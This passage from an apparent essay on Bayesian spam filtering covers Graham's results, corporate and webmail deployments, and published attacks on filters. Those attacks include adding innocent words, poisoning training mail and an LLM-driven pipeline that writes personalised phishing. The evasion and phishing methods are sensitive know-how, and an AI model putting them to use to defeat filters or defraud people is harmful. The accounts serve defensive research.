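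The filter also produced three false positives that month. One was the all-capitals message from Egypt. The other two were newsletters from companies Graham had bought from, which had just begun using commercial bulk mailers, so their mail had the headers and style of spam. Including two other false positives, a notice about a back-ordered purchase and a party reminder, Graham counted five in about 7,740 legitimate messages, a rate of 0.06%. If those 7,740 include the 4,000 from 2002, all five were among the most recent 3,740 or so, and the recent rate would be about 0.13%.

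Graham's count of false positives also depended on his judgement about what to include. He left out four messages that were not quite ordinary mail: two that reached him because of a typing error in the address, one from a person who took him for someone else, and a reply from a bulk mailing company to which he had written while pretending to be a customer. Including them would raise the count from five to nine and the rate from 0.06% to 0.12%. Graham himself did not trust the 0.06% figure, because the sample was small and because he regarded false positives as bugs and expected to fix some of them.

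Some other people reported similar success, but others did not. Brian Burton, who wrote SpamProbe, told Graham that it caught 99.9% of his spam. On TREC's public collection two years later, SpamProbe caught 97.9% of the spam and lost 0.15% of the ham. Burton's figure could still be accurate, since he was running a program he understood thoroughly on mail he knew well, which few other users could do.

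Jeff Atwood, a programmer who used POPFile but had not written it, reported in Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* that it sorted his mail with 95% accuracy within a day of being installed, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. POPFile's errors on the TREC public collection work out to a similar overall accuracy of 98.9%. Accuracy combines missed spam with misclassified legitimate mail, so Atwood's figures don't show how much legitimate mail he lost. A commenter on Slashdot (2003) reported that a different program, SpamAssassin, caught only around 90% of the commenter's spam, even with occasional training on sorted folders.

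### Why Graham's filter beat an earlier one

Graham's filter did much better than Pantel and Lin's filter of 1998 on both kinds of error, by a margin too large to be chance. He had not tried to reproduce their experiment, but from reading their paper he picked out five differences that probably explained the gap:

- Pantel and Lin trained on only about 600 messages, so few that the filter's accuracy should still have been rising.
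- They ignored the headers. Graham thought this was probably the most important difference, and admitted that his own first filters had done the same because he wanted to keep the problem neat.
- They stemmed the words, which means reducing "mailing" and "mailed" to "mail". This saves data but discards any difference between the forms.
- They combined all the tokens in a message, while Graham used only the fifteen strongest. He argued that using all of them lets through long spams that tell a life story before the sales pitch, and makes it easy for a spammer to dilute a message with random text.
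- They did not bias the filter against false positives, while he counted every occurrence in ham twice.

A test could separate the effects of all five, because a programmer can change each one in a single filter without changing the mail or the rest of the program. Reversing them one at a time would take six runs, including one with nothing reversed. Trying every combination would take 32 runs but would be more informative, because the effects probably depend on one another. Stemming, for instance, pools the counts of related words, which could help a filter with 600 training messages but harm one with 8,000.

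Some of the reasons are more convincing than others even without a test. The bias against false positives cannot by itself explain why Graham's filter did better, because it makes messages look more innocent and so lets more spam through, and his filter also missed far less spam. Using headers has some independent support, since Sahami and colleagues' filter caught more spam once they added features such as the sender's type of domain, though not all of those features came from the headers.

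Graham's list also leaves out differences in the mail the two programs were tested on. His correspondence was full of programming terms that almost never occurred in spam, and Pantel and Lin's test mail may have been harder to sort. Checking this would require running both programs on the same messages.

### A company with 2,000 accounts

Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, describe installing a Bayesian filter for a whole organisation. They administered the mail of VHA, an alliance of non-profit American hospitals, which had more than 2,000 accounts at its headquarters and about 30 regional offices. VHA helped hospitals buy medical supplies, so its legitimate mail sometimes mentioned Viagra. The system handled about 1.85 million messages a month, 70% of them incoming.

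The administrators first tried fixed rules, but spammers monitored which messages got through and changed their messages accordingly. They then tried Vipul's Razor, a shared database of known spam similar to Pyzor. It blocked 30% of incoming mail, but users noticed no improvement, and complaints about offensive spam increased. The administrators later estimated that about two thirds of incoming mail was spam. If that was already true when they tried Razor, about half of the mail that still reached inboxes would have been spam.

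In April 2003 they installed Bogofilter with one word list for the whole company, although Graham and many others expected such filters to need a separate list for each user.

#### Training and testing

To train the filter, they collected several days of mail, more than 220,000 messages. They discarded about half as bounces and other automatic traffic, and counted all outgoing mail as ham. Two administrators spent most of a week sorting the rest, usually looking only at the headers to protect their colleagues' privacy. Once they had sorted about 30,000 messages, they used Bogofilter to suggest labels for others. When Bogofilter persistently disagreed with them about a message, the human label was wrong more often than not. They set aside nearly 20,000 messages, such as jokes of the day and religious mailings, as too ambiguous to label.

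They then tested the filter on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. The table gives the results for the settings they adopted. In production, the system delivered "unsure" messages to the inbox.

| Test round | Ham marked as spam | Ham marked unsure | Spam marked as ham | Spam marked unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 46 | 8 | 72 |
| 2, after more training on other mail | 3 | 47 | 8 | 70 |
| 3, after training on errors in the test mail | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
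| 4, after further training on the test mail | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Only the first two rounds are a fair test, because by the third the filter had learned from its mistakes on the same 10,000 messages. In the first round it would have blocked 98.4% of spam and 0.06% of ham. Real mail was probably harder to classify, since the administrators had removed the ambiguous messages and some of the ham was the company's own outgoing mail.

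#### Results in production

Bogofilter blocked between 700,000 and 1 million messages a month, or about 40 for each user on every working day. From user reports, logs and manual inspection, Blosser and Josephsen estimated that it stopped 98–99% of spam and had done so for more than a year. At that rate, two to four spams a week would reach each user, which fits their observation that users found more than a few a week odd and would call the support desk. They wrote that the problem was solved from their users' perspective. The administrators removed every other spam filter, which makes VHA an unusually clear case of a word-probability filter working alone.

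Their evidence on lost mail is much weaker. They heard of only five false positives in all that time, and attributed three to wrong user reports or to personal mail about PayPal. The other two were an employee reward that read just like spam ("click here to redeem it") and a staff survey. The English version of the survey got through, but the filter classified a version that also included Spanish as spam, because most of the Spanish it had processed was in spam.

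But the system refused spam before accepting it, so recipients had no quarantine folder to check for lost messages. The sender got an error notice, and the administrators learned of the mistake only if someone followed up. VHA received roughly 400,000 legitimate messages a month. If the filter had blocked 0.06% of them, as in the first test round, it would have lost about 240 a month. That rate is imprecise because it is based on three errors in 5,000, and corrections may have improved the filter later, but even a rate of 0.01% would mean about 40 lost messages a month. The five errors reported in more than a year are therefore probably a small fraction of the total.

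Mail that users disagreed about supports the same conclusion. During the trial, some users reported a bulk message as spam while others reported the same message as legitimate. One user wanted a home-improvement mailing list's gardening advice but considered its roofing advice spam. These conflicts later seemed to disappear. Blosser and Josephsen thought the filter was most likely blocking this mail, and that the people who had wanted it were "not actually noticing". If so, users were losing mail they had wanted without reporting it, though a business may find that acceptable.

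#### Labour and other deployments

The filter took little work to maintain. Users forwarded spam that got through, and an administrator checked each report before the filter learned from it. One correction usually took care of all similar messages, so 15 to 20 corrections a day were enough, and the job took one person four hours a week. Without the filter, 2,000 users deleting 40 spams a day each, at one second per message, would have spent about 111 hours a week. But the saving depended on two administrators who had studied the theory, written their own training tools and tested the settings. Blosser and Josephsen warned that Bayesian filters were not a turnkey product.

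Blosser and Josephsen also mentioned two larger installations where all users shared a single word list. York University in Toronto had introduced Bogofilter for 60,000 accounts too recently to have reliable figures. A large Australian internet provider used a modified version for 150,000 mailboxes, with an estimated catch rate of 95% and no reported false positives in six months. Each week its staff trained the filter on 100 to 300 messages it had marked unsure, without input from users. Shared lists could therefore work at this scale, though possibly less well than personal ones. Blosser and Josephsen acknowledged that individuals were reporting 99.9% or more, but suspected their own figure was lower because they trained only on the errors users reported.

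### Hotmail's change of algorithm

Large webmail services had far more training mail than VHA, but they were a more valuable target for spammers. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, and then left the filter unchanged for many months. This worked for a while because spam changed slowly, and words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good evidence of spam. As more people used filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add, and Microsoft needed more training mail and more frequent updates.

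By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to say whether a message they had received was spam or good, which gave it a steady supply of labelled mail of both kinds. VHA's administrators, by contrast, had mostly received reports of missed spam, and worried that the filter might begin to block legitimate mail as their word list filled with words seen only in spam.

Hotmail also stopped relying on naive Bayes. Microsoft's researchers reported that logistic regression and support vector machines, another method that sets all the word weights together, could halve the spam that got past the filter. Naive Bayes was still quicker to train, but by then a program could fit weights to more than a million messages in about an hour.

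Tests by Kołcz and Yih support this claim, though the size of the gain varied. Going by their averages, logistic regression reduced missed spam by about a third on Hotmail's mail and by about 70% on the two TREC collections. Results on old mail can be too favourable, however. Hotmail's staff found that some techniques worked well on a broad range of past messages, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. The move away from naive Bayes is good evidence that a large provider could do better, but Hotmail introduced the new algorithm along with more labels and faster updates, so the reported improvement in the live service cannot be credited to the algorithm alone.

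### Gmail's published figures

People who say that spam is solved often have Gmail in mind. In an early account of its filter, Google (2007) offered a video of its engineers and grateful comments from users, including one who received an average of 2,500 emails a day. The comments show that some people with enormous amounts of spam could still use email, but because Google chose which comments to print, they cannot show how common that experience was.

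Somanchi (2015), a Gmail product manager, wrote in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average inbox. According to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*, Somanchi put the false positive rate at 0.05%, close to the rate Graham had found in his own mail.

The share of an inbox that is spam differs from the share of spam that a filter misses. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* quotes another Google manager, Andy Wen, as saying that 50–70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. If 600 of 1,000 incoming messages are spam, an inbox with the 400 ham messages and 0.1% spam contains 0.4 spam messages on average. The filter has then caught about 99.93% of the spam, which agrees with Wen's claim of "over 99.9%". Both figures depend on how Google learns that a delivered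 message was spam. If it relies on user reports, it will miss any spam that users delete without reporting.

Google had used machine learning against spam since the beginning, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts* (2015). In 2015 it added neural networks to catch spam that looked like wanted mail. SecurityWeek reported that the filter also adapted to individual preferences, because some people want newsletters and others don't. Graham had wanted personal word counts for the same reason, but Gmail could combine personal preferences with what it learned from other users.

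In 2019 Gmail's product manager Neil Kumaran announced new spam-filtering models built with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Kumaran told VentureBeat that Gmail already used rules and earlier machine learning, and that the new models were good at catching some of the spam that was left. They blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019) put the number of users at 1.5 billion, so the gain was about one message per user every fifteen days.

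It is also hard to reconcile with Google's other figures. The company had earlier said it stopped 10 million spam and malicious emails a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. If that was already more than 99.9% of the total, only about 14 million a day were getting through, far fewer than the additional 100 million. The total may have grown since then, or the new models may have caught messages that another part of the system would have stopped anyway. Either way, nobody can work out from these figures how much the filter improved.

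The next published change was aimed at disguised text. Google (2023) described RETVec, a component that turns text into numbers for a classifier. It works from characters, which makes the classifier less sensitive to misspellings, invisible characters and letters that look alike. The classifier was a Transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. Replacing the old component with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the use of Google's specialised processors by 83%.

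These are relative changes. If the detection rate means the share of spam caught, the old classifier caught at most about 72%, because a 38% increase from any higher figure would exceed 100%. So the result must describe one classifier, or perhaps only the difficult mail that reached it, rather than Gmail's defences as a whole.

By December 2024 Gmail also had a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credited this model with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, even though mail traffic had surged. This comparison is more useful than most because it concerns what reached people's inboxes, but reports would also fall if users became less inclined to make them. Google still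 claimed to block "more than 99.9%" overall, as it had before the new models of 2019. That claim can stay true while the number of missed messages changes greatly, since going from 99.9% to 99.99% would remove nine tenths of them.

Whatever the exact rates, Gmail's record is strong evidence that filtering can keep an ordinary inbox usable. It is weak evidence for naive Bayes, because naive Bayes is only one kind of machine learning and Gmail also draws on reports from a huge number of users and on several other defences.

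### Where Bayesian filters still run

Word-probability filters have survived mainly in free software. SpamAssassin still includes its Bayesian component, as does Rspamd, a newer filter for mail servers that learns from sorted mail and counts combinations of nearby words. In both programs, the Bayesian result is one of many that add points to a total. Under SpamAssassin's standard settings, even a message that the Bayesian component rates as almost certain spam needs points from other evidence, such as a blocklist entry or a suspicious link, to reach the usual threshold of 5.

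The email program Thunderbird is closer to what Graham had in mind. Its junk filter runs on the user's own computer and learns from the messages the user marks as junk or not junk. For many users, however, it receives only the mail that their provider's filter has already let through. A Thunderbird user with a Gmail account might report that the Bayesian filter catches half of the remaining spam. That would be a real benefit, but it would apply only to the fraction of a percent of spam that Google had missed.

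## Attacks on the filters, in experiments and in practice

In August 2002 Graham argued that even spammers who knew exactly how his filter worked could not get past it just by avoiding a few suspicious words, because it weighs the whole message, including the headers. Their spam would have to look like the recipient's ordinary mail, and since most spam is a sales pitch, that would leave them little room to sell anything. He expected future spam to shrink to a line of neutral text and a link. Keeping separate word counts for each user would also make it hard for spammers to test such messages.

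This argument assumes that the sender is selling something and that the recipient has a personal filter. Neither is always true.

### The first tricks

A year later Graham reviewed the tricks he had seen. Spam that seemed designed to beat Bayesian filters had been reaching him for only a couple of months. A spammer can lower a message's score by adding innocent tokens or removing incriminating ones, and spammers were trying both.

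Spammers inserted random dictionary words or passages from books and news articles to add innocent tokens. Most of the random words had never occurred in Graham's mail, so they had little effect, and the passages resembled neither his spam nor his legitimate mail. Randomly generated sender names, such as Krystal and Louella, made the spam easier to catch because none of the many strangers who had sent him legitimate mail had those names.

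Disguising words typical of spam also backfired. "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 in his filter, lower than it would be for most people because he often corresponded about spam. "V1agra" had 0.9998, so the misspelling raised the odds of spam from about 65 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. A misspelling helps only the first few spammers who use it, because the filter then learns it. Breaking up words with spaces backfired too, because legitimate mail rarely contains stray letters. A single letter S in the subject line had a spam probability of 0.9427.

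Graham thought spammers were likely to get past the filters only by rewriting their pitch in innocent language, which would be laborious. An advertisement for mortgages can hardly avoid "mortgage" (0.9995), "lenders" (0.9862) and "refinance" (0.9612). Spammers' software could insert or misspell words, but rewriting a message, he wrote, "would take AI".

His filter still missed a little spam, mostly short texts with a link, as he had predicted. He took this as a sign that spam was retreating, because spammers had moved their pitch to a website and every extra click loses some customers. But this was one mailbox, with a technical vocabulary that spammers could not easily guess, and their tricks were crude compared with those that researchers soon tried.

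### Adding innocent words

Opinions on whether added words fooled Bayesian filters tended to follow commercial interests. Graham-Cumming (2006) noted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that two companies selling other kinds of filter said the trick worked, while a company selling a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

Graham-Cumming had tested the trick on his own program, POPFile, and presented the results in 2004. He added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then assumed that the spammer could detect which messages got through by including a web bug in each one, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter to identify which added words were associated with delivery. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found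 a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter. The attack fails if the mail program does not load remote images.

Adding common words to spam works better than adding random ones against some filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes and CRM114 on public collections of mail, then tested them on one short spam with different numbers of words added, making 1,000 versions for each number. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the rest as unsure. It classified none as legitimate when the 100 words were chosen at random from a dictionary. CRM114, which also uses sequences of words, caught every version, even with 400 words added.

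Training SpamBayes on the original spam reduced the number of versions that passed from 943 to 735, but with 200 common words added, all 1,000 still passed. Wittel and Wu did not train it on the altered messages, although a user correcting its mistakes would have. Critics also objected that the test messages had minimal headers, which removed much of the evidence SpamBayes normally uses.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much a spammer's knowledge helped in getting past filters. They used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled to build a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. They set both to block 10% of ham, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes, and estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

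| What the spammer uses | Test messages needed | Words to add, naive Bayes | Words to add, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | none | does not work | does not work |
| Lists of common English words | none | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | none | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Access to the filter, quick search | 3,000–4,300 | 59 | 20 |
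| Access to the filter, thorough search | 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Random words made messages look more like spam, because so many spams already contained them. The third method needs only a collection of spam and some ordinary text, such as news articles. But the best source of text for attacking one of the two filters was the worst for the other, and a spammer without access to the filter could not tell which source to use.

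A spammer who can test messages against the filter starts with one message that passes and one that is blocked, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The result is a message that is blocked by the difference of a single word. The spammer then adds other words to this message, one at a time, and any word that makes it pass is one the filter treats as a sign of legitimate mail. A spammer who cannot run such tests needs about four times as many added words to get spam past naive Bayes (112 instead of 29) and about 17 times as many to get it past logistic regression (149 instead of 9).

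Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking the filter, missing 31% less spam. But it was much easier for a spammer with access to the filter to beat, because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding the single word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail moved a typical blocked spam 63% of the way to passing, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Tests on old mail, in which logistic regression usually does better, do not reveal this weakness.

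Lowd and Meek then applied the word lists to real spam, adding up to 100 words to each message. With the list from the thorough search, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam, and logistic regression blocked over 99% less. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The spam in the second test carried words from the same lists, so the experiment shows that the filters could recover from a known list, but it didn't test them against a spammer who kept searching for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

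These were shared filters, whereas Graham's prediction was about personal ones. Lowd and Meek pointed out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Most spammers would not send thousands of test messages to reach one person.

Some weaknesses came from the details of a particular program. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes a way to get spam past POPFile by exploiting how it counted words. POPFile counted every occurrence of a word, so each repetition of an innocent word lowered the spam score further, whereas SpamBayes counted only whether a message contained the word.

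### Corrupting the training mail

An attacker can mislead a filter that keeps learning by sending it messages written to distort its training. Graham-Cumming tried this on a standard naive Bayes filter that trained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it spams whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each one enlarged the spam collection without adding any real spam vocabulary, so every genuine spam word made up a smaller share of the collection and became weaker evidence of spam.

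The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user, but has to send an enormous amount of mail. The filter's catch rate fell from 99.80% to under 97% only after 341,700 extra messages, or about 3,400 for each additional spam message delivered. Either deleting rare words from the database or not training on every message prevents the attack.

An attacker can also try to make a filter block legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes this way in 2008, using 10,000 messages from TREC's public collection as training mail. Their attack messages contained tens of thousands of words each. When the user correctly marks such a message as spam, the filter then treats every word in it as stronger evidence of spam, including the words of ordinary correspondence.

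With 101 of these messages, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. The attacker needed to know only which language the user wrote in. This attack drew on a list of 90,000 words used in online discussion groups. An English dictionary of 98,568 words was less effective because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the other messages combined. A filter could refuse to learn from such large messages, but an attacker could respond by spreading the words across more messages.

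In a second experiment, the attacker wanted to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sent 300 spams containing words that the message was likely to include. In tests on only 20 target messages, the attack changed the classification of 60% of them when the attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly, and well-informed attackers succeeded about 90% of the time.

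These attacks do their damage through retraining, so retraining cannot be the remedy. Nelson and colleagues instead tested each message before letting the filter learn from it. They trained a small filter with and without the message, and rejected the message if it made the filter misclassify much more ham. In a preliminary trial, this test rejected all the dictionary-attack messages and none of 120 ordinary spams. It did not work against the targeted attack, which affects only a message that has yet to arrive.

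These attacks are better suited to sabotage than to bulk spamming, because a spammer would gain little from them unless users became so annoyed that they switched their filters off.

### Disguised words and pictures

Blosser and Josephsen wrote that Bayesian filters had lost favour by late 2004, partly because of vulnerabilities "real and imagined", even though their own had been working well for more than a year. Spammers mostly used simpler methods than the researchers did, and changed them often.

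Microsoft's researchers tracked two such methods at Hotmail. The first replaces letters with numeric HTML codes, which the recipient's screen displays as normal letters. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used this trick. It was easy to detect, because legitimate mail hardly ever encodes ordinary letters, and by 2004 spammers had stopped using it. The second method splits words with invisible HTML comments or tags, and the share of spam using it rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Spammers can do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and fully processing the HTML took too much computing time for a busy mail server.

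These figures show which tricks spammers found worthwhile, but not how much of the spam got through. Spammers could judge that themselves, because anyone could open a Hotmail account and send test messages to it. This was the kind of access that made Lowd and Meek's attacks so effective.

Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had degenerated into a "cat and mouse game" between spammers and filter authors, which early supporters of Bayesian filters thought they had escaped. Yet Cormack had found newer spam no harder to filter than older spam, as long as the filter kept learning. They could both be right if spammers were rotating their tricks without making lasting progress. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old.

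Image spam was harder to filter because it put the sales pitch in a picture. An email carries a picture as encoded data, and the words appear only when the mail program displays it. A word filter that splits this data into tokens gets gibberish, which changes whenever the spammer alters a few pixels. Software that recognises text in images was too slow for mail servers at the time, and probably not accurate enough for pictures designed to confuse it.

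Graham-Cumming (2003) had already described messages that contained a linked picture and no words. Graham's filter caught these easily, because the web address and the HTML tags that display a picture had very high spam probabilities. Many providers also stopped showing pictures stored on websites, so spammers began to put the picture inside the message. Providers then looked for identical pictures, and spammers varied each copy or cut it into pieces that the mail program reassembled. They also added harmless text for the word filter to read.

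This left a Bayesian filter with only the message's headers and layout to analyze. Graham had correctly predicted that spammers would have to remove the pitch from the text, but they could still put it elsewhere in the message, where the recipient saw it without clicking.

### Spam and phishing written by language models

Language models can now easily do the rewriting that Graham said would take AI. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study of unsolicited and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025 by the security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They assumed that people had written nearly all the messages sent before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and used those messages to calibrate programs that detect machine-written text. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were generating at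 least 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier.

The study is good evidence that spammers commonly use language models, but not that this helps them get past filters, because it covered only messages that Barracuda's systems had caught.

The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used the models to correct spelling and grammar, not to change their strategies. Attackers also generated multiple versions of the same message. This should defeat systems such as Pyzor, which look for copies of known spam, but a word filter can still recognise vocabulary and links that the versions share. Correct spelling, however, removes tokens like "V1agra", which Graham's filter treated as strong evidence of spam. Another of the researchers, Asaf Cidon, was not worried as long as machine-written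 spam remained plain text, according to *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025).

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites findings that older filters based on keywords and other fixed features get significantly worse when a language model has rephrased the message. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. If accuracy here means the share of spam caught, the share missed rose more than fivefold, from 4% to 22%.

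That is a serious loss, but Lowd and Meek's filters lost far more and recovered after retraining, so a filter's performance after it has learned from machine-written spam matters more than its initial performance. Kulal and colleagues also report that their classifiers, which correct a message's spelling and then classify it using standard text features, were resilient to phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama.

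Personalised phishing is more worrying. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 7,700 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. For each employee with information online, the study's program searched the web for the person's email address, summarised the first five results in a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote a suitable message, such as a conference invitation. This cost about $0.03 per email.

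Of the people sent these messages, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic phishing. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got 24 clicks from 99 delivered messages. All the employees had been told to expect phishing training, so an unannounced attack might have drawn more clicks.

The university's spam filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested their attacks on it. They measured clicks separately, with the filter set to let through everything from their server. The filter was a commercial product, not a naive Bayes program, and a filter that learned from early reports might have caught later messages. Czybik and colleagues note that the names of their invented senders would have been a reliable clue.

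### Selling compared with fraud

Graham's prediction held up well for bulk selling where people had personal filters, since Graham-Cumming needed thousands of messages to beat just one. In a 2004 discussion among Python programmers, *spam classification breaker*, a contributor described an easier method that spammers already used, though very rarely. The spammer replies to the target's post on a public mailing list and quotes it in full. The reply passes the filter because it is full of the target's own words. The trade-off, as Graham had predicted, is that the spammer has to prepare a separate reply for each person, and it makes a poor sales pitch.

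The prediction held less well for shared filters, which most people came to rely on. At a provider like Hotmail, a spam did not have to resemble any one recipient's mail. A hundred or so well-chosen words could get it through to many people at once, until the provider retrained the filter. Frequent retraining and other defences protected these users more than the difficulty of imitating their mail did.

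Language models have made imitation much cheaper, but probably not cheap enough for ordinary selling. At $0.03 each, personalised emails cost 150 times as much as the cheapest bulk mail of 2002. At Graham's rate of 15 replies per million, each reply would cost $2,000. Personalised messages would surely draw more replies, but they would need far more to cover their cost. Rewording one advertisement for a whole campaign costs almost nothing, but the message still has to include what is for sale and how to buy it, and a filter can learn from those details.

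Graham's prediction failed for targeted fraud. He assumed that looking like ordinary mail would spoil a spammer's message, but a fraudster who poses as a colleague or a conference organiser wants the message to look ordinary. It only needs to contain a link or a request that would be normal in real correspondence.

The usual definition of spam excludes messages aimed at a specific individual, but Cormack counted automatically tailored messages as indiscriminate. In 2008 he already described spam that was signed with a colleague's name and mentioned subjects of interest to the recipient. By his standard, the thousands of emails that the program wrote in the German study are spam. The hand-written ones are not, so one could argue that a spam filter was never meant to stop them.

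## Measurements of the spam trade and the mail system

Filters recovered from most of the tricks spammers tried, and by 2007 most people with email found spam tolerable. Word-probability filters may be only part of the reason. In the same years, mail servers refused more mail from known spam sources, senders began to prove which domain their mail came from, governments passed laws against spam, and the large webmail services pooled complaints from millions of users. Surveys and measurements of the spam trade help separate these causes only roughly.

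### How much email is spam

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman put spam at about 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 80% in 2007, but don't describe a method for either figure. Specter's *Damn Spam* (*The New Yorker*, 2007) gives about 5% for 2001, which is hard to reconcile with 10% three years earlier. The early figures are probably little better than guesses.

Most later figures come from companies that filter mail, which count how much of their customers' incoming mail they classify as spam. The results therefore depend on who the customers are and what the company calls spam. MessageLabs reported 40% for 2003 and 73% for 2004, according to Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam, but the harmful impact of unsolicited messages*. Specter writes that Hotmail processed four billion messages a day in 2007 and delivered 600 million, which implies that 85% were spam.

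Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts spam at 44.99% of email that year. The figure comes from the security company's own products, and its "spam" can include scams, phishing and malware (Kaspersky, 2026). The review site EmailToolTester gives 56.63% for 2017, 45.6% for 2023 and 51.8% for 2025, and describes the last figure as the end of a long decline. The rise between 2023 and 2025 may not be real. EmailToolTester cites Statista, whose *Spam share of global email traffic 2011-2023* (2024) uses Kaspersky's data. Since Kaspersky's figure for 2025 is slightly below 45.6%, the 51.8% probably comes from a different source with a different method.

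| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam per 100 other messages | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 10% | 11 | Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, no method given |
| 2003 | 40% | 67 | MessageLabs |
| 2004 | 73% | 270 | MessageLabs |
| 2007 | up to 80% | 400 | Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, no method given |
| 2007 | 85% | 567 | Hotmail's incoming mail |
| 2017 | 56.6% | 131 | EmailToolTester, probably from Kaspersky |
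| 2023 | 45.6% | 84 | EmailToolTester, probably from Kaspersky |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 82 | Kaspersky |

When spam grows from 10% to 80% of email, its share rises 8-fold, but the number of spams for each legitimate message (third column) rises 36-fold.

Spam's share of email has fallen since 2007, but spammers do not appear to send less. Specter put total email in 2007 at 171 billion messages a day, more than 100 billion of them spam. EmailToolTester's total for 2025 is 376.4 billion a day, of which 45%, or about 169 billion, is spam. These rough totals give no indication that filters have driven spammers out of business.

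### What users noticed

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans about spam in four telephone surveys. The table combines Pew's 2005 results with those in its *Spam 2007* (2007).

| Users who said that spam had | June 2003 | February 2004 | January 2005 | February 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made them trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| reduced their use of email | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
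| made being online (in 2007, using email) unpleasant or annoying | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |

The share of respondents who called spam a big problem fell from 25% in 2003 to 18% in 2007, and the share who said it was no problem at all rose from 16% to 28%. Pew's 2005 report gives a much higher figure for "big problem", 52%. Pew probably asked a different question that year, since it compared spam with pop-up advertisements and viruses.

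The best evidence for filtering in these surveys comes from comparing them with the volume of spam. MessageLabs' figures imply that the number of spams per legitimate message quadrupled between 2003 and 2004. Yet in January 2005 only 28% of people with a personal account said they were getting more spam than a year before, while 22% said they were getting less. Pew concluded that little of the extra spam was reaching inboxes, and suggested better filters, more filters and more careful users as possible reasons. Pew did not ask how people's filters worked, but it found that by 2007, 71% of email users relied on one from their provider or employer, up from 65% two years earlier, and 41% applied filters of their own.

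Users may also have minded spam less for reasons unrelated to filters. The share who reported receiving pornographic spam, which bothered people far more than any other kind, fell from 71% in 2004 to 52% in 2007. Internet News' *Americans Learning to Live With Spam Agita* quotes Pew's Deborah Fallows as suggesting that people were "getting used to spam, or becoming resigned to it". The 2007 survey gives some support to this idea, because fewer people than before called spam a big problem even though 37% of users said it had increased in their personal inbox and only 10% said it had decreased.

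Trust in email did not recover and was slightly lower in 2007 than in 2003, though the difference is within the surveys' margin of error. Phishing may be one reason, since a filter that removes hundreds of advertisements does little for trust if it lets through one convincing fraud. In 2007, 36% of users said they had received phishing emails, about the same as in 2005.

Even good filters at the time let some spam into the inbox. In one month, Specter's filters sent 4,321 messages from three addresses' incoming mail to spam folders and missed about a hundred. They caught about 98% of the spam, but Specter still saw about three spam messages a day.

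### What a better filter costs a spammer

A spammer's income depends on the spam that filters miss, so a small improvement in the catch rate can cut that income drastically. Suppose that one in every 50,000 messages that reach an inbox leads to a sale, and the spammer earns $50 per sale. The table shows the result of sending a million messages, first for someone who pays $80 to have them sent and then for someone who can send them for $5.

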